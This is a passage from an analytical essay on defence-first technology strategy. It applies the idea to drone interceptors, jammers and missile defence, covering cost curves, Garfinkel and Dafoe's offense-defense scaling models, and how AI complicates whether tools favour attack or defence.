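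Russia had been launching Shaheds for years before Ukraine could produce interceptors in bulk, but the interceptors still helped. This supports a conclusion in the first version of *Differential technology development* (2022), that the strategy can be useful even after a harmful technology has spread widely. Kyiv's new jammers also came after the drones they were meant to stop, and America's rivals began working on ways round its missile defences decades before Golden Dome.

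Mass production can make a defence cheaper as well as more plentiful. Sandberg cites solar panels, whose price has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped. If interceptors followed the same curve, three doublings of total output, from 100,000 to 800,000, would cut the price of a $4,000 interceptor to about $2,050. Nobody has shown that interceptors follow this curve, and attack drones should get cheaper in the same way. The cost-exchange ratio improves for the defender only if the defender's total output doubles more often than the attacker's.

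The strategy requires that rivals can't cancel the gain from a defensive technology. This requirement separates drones from the examples usually given for the strategy, such as solar power replacing coal. Nobody redesigned coal power to defeat solar panels, but attackers can redesign drones to defeat new defences. Sandberg writes that the strategy will fail in situations that are zero-sum, or that people see as zero-sum, and war is usually close to a zero-sum situation because one side's gain is the other's loss.

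Developing defensive technology first is not always hopeless against an opponent. Sandberg's clearest example is encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which engineers are installing before anyone has a quantum computer powerful enough to break today's codes. If the mathematics holds, attackers will have no easy way to break it. But attackers have found ways to counter interceptor drones, jammers and missile defences, though countering missile defences took decades.

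Such responses may cancel only part of the gain. Russia's jet-powered drones, for example, cost more than its propeller drones, and it launched fewer drones a month while switching to them. A defence that makes the attacker pay more for each hit is still worth having. With missile defence, the defender often pays more instead, because a decoy or an extra warhead can cost less than the interceptors needed to stop it.

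Developing defensive technology first requires someone to steer the funding. If many people can each launch a harmful technology, one person's misjudgement is enough to release it. Sandberg points out that this effect helps protective technology, which needs only one funder to see its value. The Sting, for example, came from a group of volunteers. Many firms can also make jammers, but only a government with a huge budget can build a national missile shield.

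Slowing down the dangerous technology is much harder than speeding up protection. Sandberg finds that bans tend to fail when a technology can be developed cheaply and out of sight, people have strong reasons to want it, and many parties are involved. All of this is true of attack drones. Bans tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, as missile defences were in 1972. For drones, then, speeding up protection is the only realistic half of the strategy.

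Buterin wants to use methods such as quadratic funding, a matching scheme that favours projects with many donors, to pay for protective projects that have no obvious customers. In the basic form of quadratic funding, $1 each from 100 people brings a project $10,000 in all, while $100 from one person brings only $100. He accepts the criticism that it often becomes a popularity contest. Interceptors don't need such help because armies buy them, but realistic testing or shared standards that let different countries' radars work together might need it.

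### What happens when both sides spend more

The balance between attack and defence can shift as budgets grow, even without new technology. Scholars often describe the balance as a fixed ratio. At 3 to 1, an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, and $6 million to beat one who spends $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the ratio often changes with the level of spending. In their simplest example, a wall along half a border barely helps because the attacker goes round it, so doubling the defender's spending to complete the wall much more than doubles the protection.

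They apply the idea to software flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws that nobody knows about, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If the attacker puts in A units of effort and the defender puts in D, with neither above N, the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D) / N usable flaws.

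| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides increase their spending equally, the increase first helps the attacker and then the defender. At low spending, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so the attacker can still use nearly all the flaws it finds. At high spending, the defender finds almost every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. The pattern appears when a defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there, and enough money lets the defender cover every point.

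Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors can miss, and too many in the same airspace would get in each other's way. In the model that Garfinkel and Dafoe use, the number of missiles that get through is A × (1 − P)^(D/A), where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors and P the chance that an interceptor hits. If P is 60 per cent and the defender launches 100 interceptors against 100 missiles, 40 missiles get through. If both sides launch ten times as many, 400 get through. To hold the number at 40 against 1,000 missiles, the defender would need about 3,500 interceptors, 35 times as many as before.

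Most of today's interceptor drones are used up when they destroy an attacker, so this formula fits them fairly well. Garfinkel and Dafoe think large swarms could eventually work differently, because defending drones might hover around the target they are protecting, coordinate, and destroy several attackers in turn. They think it plausible but far from certain that defenders would then benefit from growth on both sides. Guns and microwave weapons, which can also engage several drones, might reach that point sooner.

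A country's airspace probably combines both patterns. Each Ukrainian crew covers only a small area, so a thin belt of crews leaves routes around it, like an unfinished wall, and a dense belt closes them. But an attacker can send hundreds of drones through one sector, where the missile formula applies. Ukraine's interception rate rose between December 2025 and May 2026 even though the attacks grew. This is consistent with the formula, because Ukraine was probably also launching more interceptors for each attacking drone.

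Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, which supports developing defensive technology first. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* complicates that view with a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a strong advantage and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then have to arm heavily to keep the peace and any war that breaks out is large. When attack has a strong advantage, war is likely but shorter and less destructive.

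If that model is right, a small improvement in defence could make things worse for states that start where attack dominates, by turning short wars into long ones. A partial shift towards defence may therefore not bring a proportional benefit. However, a quick conquest can also be a disaster for the people conquered, regardless of the armies' losses.

Some writers doubt that technology shifts the balance much, citing records of deaths in war that show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. That seems right, since deaths also depend on how often states choose to fight, and a strong defence may deter wars, which then never appear in the record.

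### How AI makes the choice harder

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that most AI systems are neither offensive nor defensive in themselves. Six factors influence which way a system tips:

- what it is capable of;
- who can use it and who controls access;
- how easily people can modify it;
- how its developers release it and how it spreads;
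- what safeguards it has;
- the social and political setting.

For interceptor software, ease of modification probably matters most. If a company encrypts the model and keeps the training tools to itself, customers will find it much harder to retrain an interceptor to attack ground targets, though this doesn't restrain the company or its government.

Corsi and colleagues also think that attackers often have a natural advantage with AI, because exploiting one weakness takes less planning than protecting everything. That is true of disinformation, one of their examples, and of a drone fleet that can choose which power station to hit. It is less true of a single interception, where the defender can wait for the drone to arrive. They list autonomous weapons as examples of offensive AI, but define defensive AI by its use to detect and respond to threats. An interceptor that finds its own targets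 is the hardest case to classify because it fits both descriptions.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that it is still uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cyberattacks. This is a problem for the defence-first strategy, because funders can't choose defensive tools if they can't tell which side a tool favours. The uncertainty is greatest for general-purpose AI, and much smaller for a jammer or a net.

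In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) focus on who gets a technology. They propose keeping terrorists from getting AI that could help them build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, by tracking AI chips, guarding the files that contain trained models and building safeguards into AI products. They also want states to adopt AI-enabled weapons to remain competitive. By that logic, a government could share interceptor software with allies but shouldn't publish it.

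This rule is sensible for preventing terrorism, but it does not reassure people who fear the states that keep the weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that protective systems can be dangerous in a state's hands. Their list of possible "superweapons" includes a missile defence that removes a rival's ability to strike back.

### The main objections and the replies

Critics of d/acc often argue, as Madariaga did, that almost any technology can serve either attack or defense. The usual reply is that technologies differ in how much they favor defense, and that a strategy can use this difference without a sharp line between offensive and defensive technologies. That reply works for nets, jammers and encryption, where the difference is large. It is much weaker for guidance software. Controlling who receives that software is a better answer, but the cheapest modules have already spread too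 far for controls to achieve much.

A second objection is that defences help aggressors too. Suppose two neighbours can each launch 1,000 drones, and a good defence stops 80 per cent. If only the aggressor has the defence, it hits its neighbour with 1,000 drones and is hit by 200. If both have it, each is hit by 200, and starting a war looks much less attractive. Supporters of the strategy can answer that likely victims should get the defence first. Cheap interceptors make that more practical, because a small country can buy or build thousands of them.

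But defences help a state keep whatever it holds, including land it has taken, as Russia's interceptors do in occupied Ukraine. A world in which defence is easy would freeze existing borders and front lines, which would benefit some countries far more than others. The only good reply to this objection is that defences built early enough can prevent the conquest.

Secrecy is a more practical difficulty. Buterin wants defensive technology to be open so that people can trust and improve it, but many defences work only while the attacker doesn't understand them. The FlyTrap umbrellas, for example, worked best on software their designers knew, so defenders who publish their models make those models easier to fool. Secrecy can also hold back invention. American law has let the government keep sensitive inventions secret since 1952, and Sandberg reports that this reduced later work building on those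 inventions, even after officials lifted the orders.

Designers can often separate what must be secret from what can be open. In modern encryption, everyone can read the method and only the key is secret. A frequency-hopping radio can work the same way, with a published design and a secret order of channels. Governments could likewise publish an interceptor's range, payload and permitted locations, which would reassure neighbours, and keep its frequencies and training data secret. The software that picks targets would still be hidden, though, and that is what a worried neighbour would most want to inspect.

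The last objection is that the threat of attack protects a country better than any defence. Hendrycks and colleagues apply this argument to AI. They expect states to deter rivals from seeking dominance through superintelligent AI by threatening to sabotage their projects, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Nearly all of these methods are offensive, though the aim may be protective.

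For nuclear weapons the objection is largely right, since no defence protects nearly as well as a second-strike capability. Still, some defences strengthen deterrence, such as interceptors around missile silos. But leaders may be tempted to carry out their threats while they still can. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

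Threats of retaliation have a poor record of deterring drone attacks. Russia and Ukraine have spent years attacking each other's factories and energy supplies, and neither has made the other stop.
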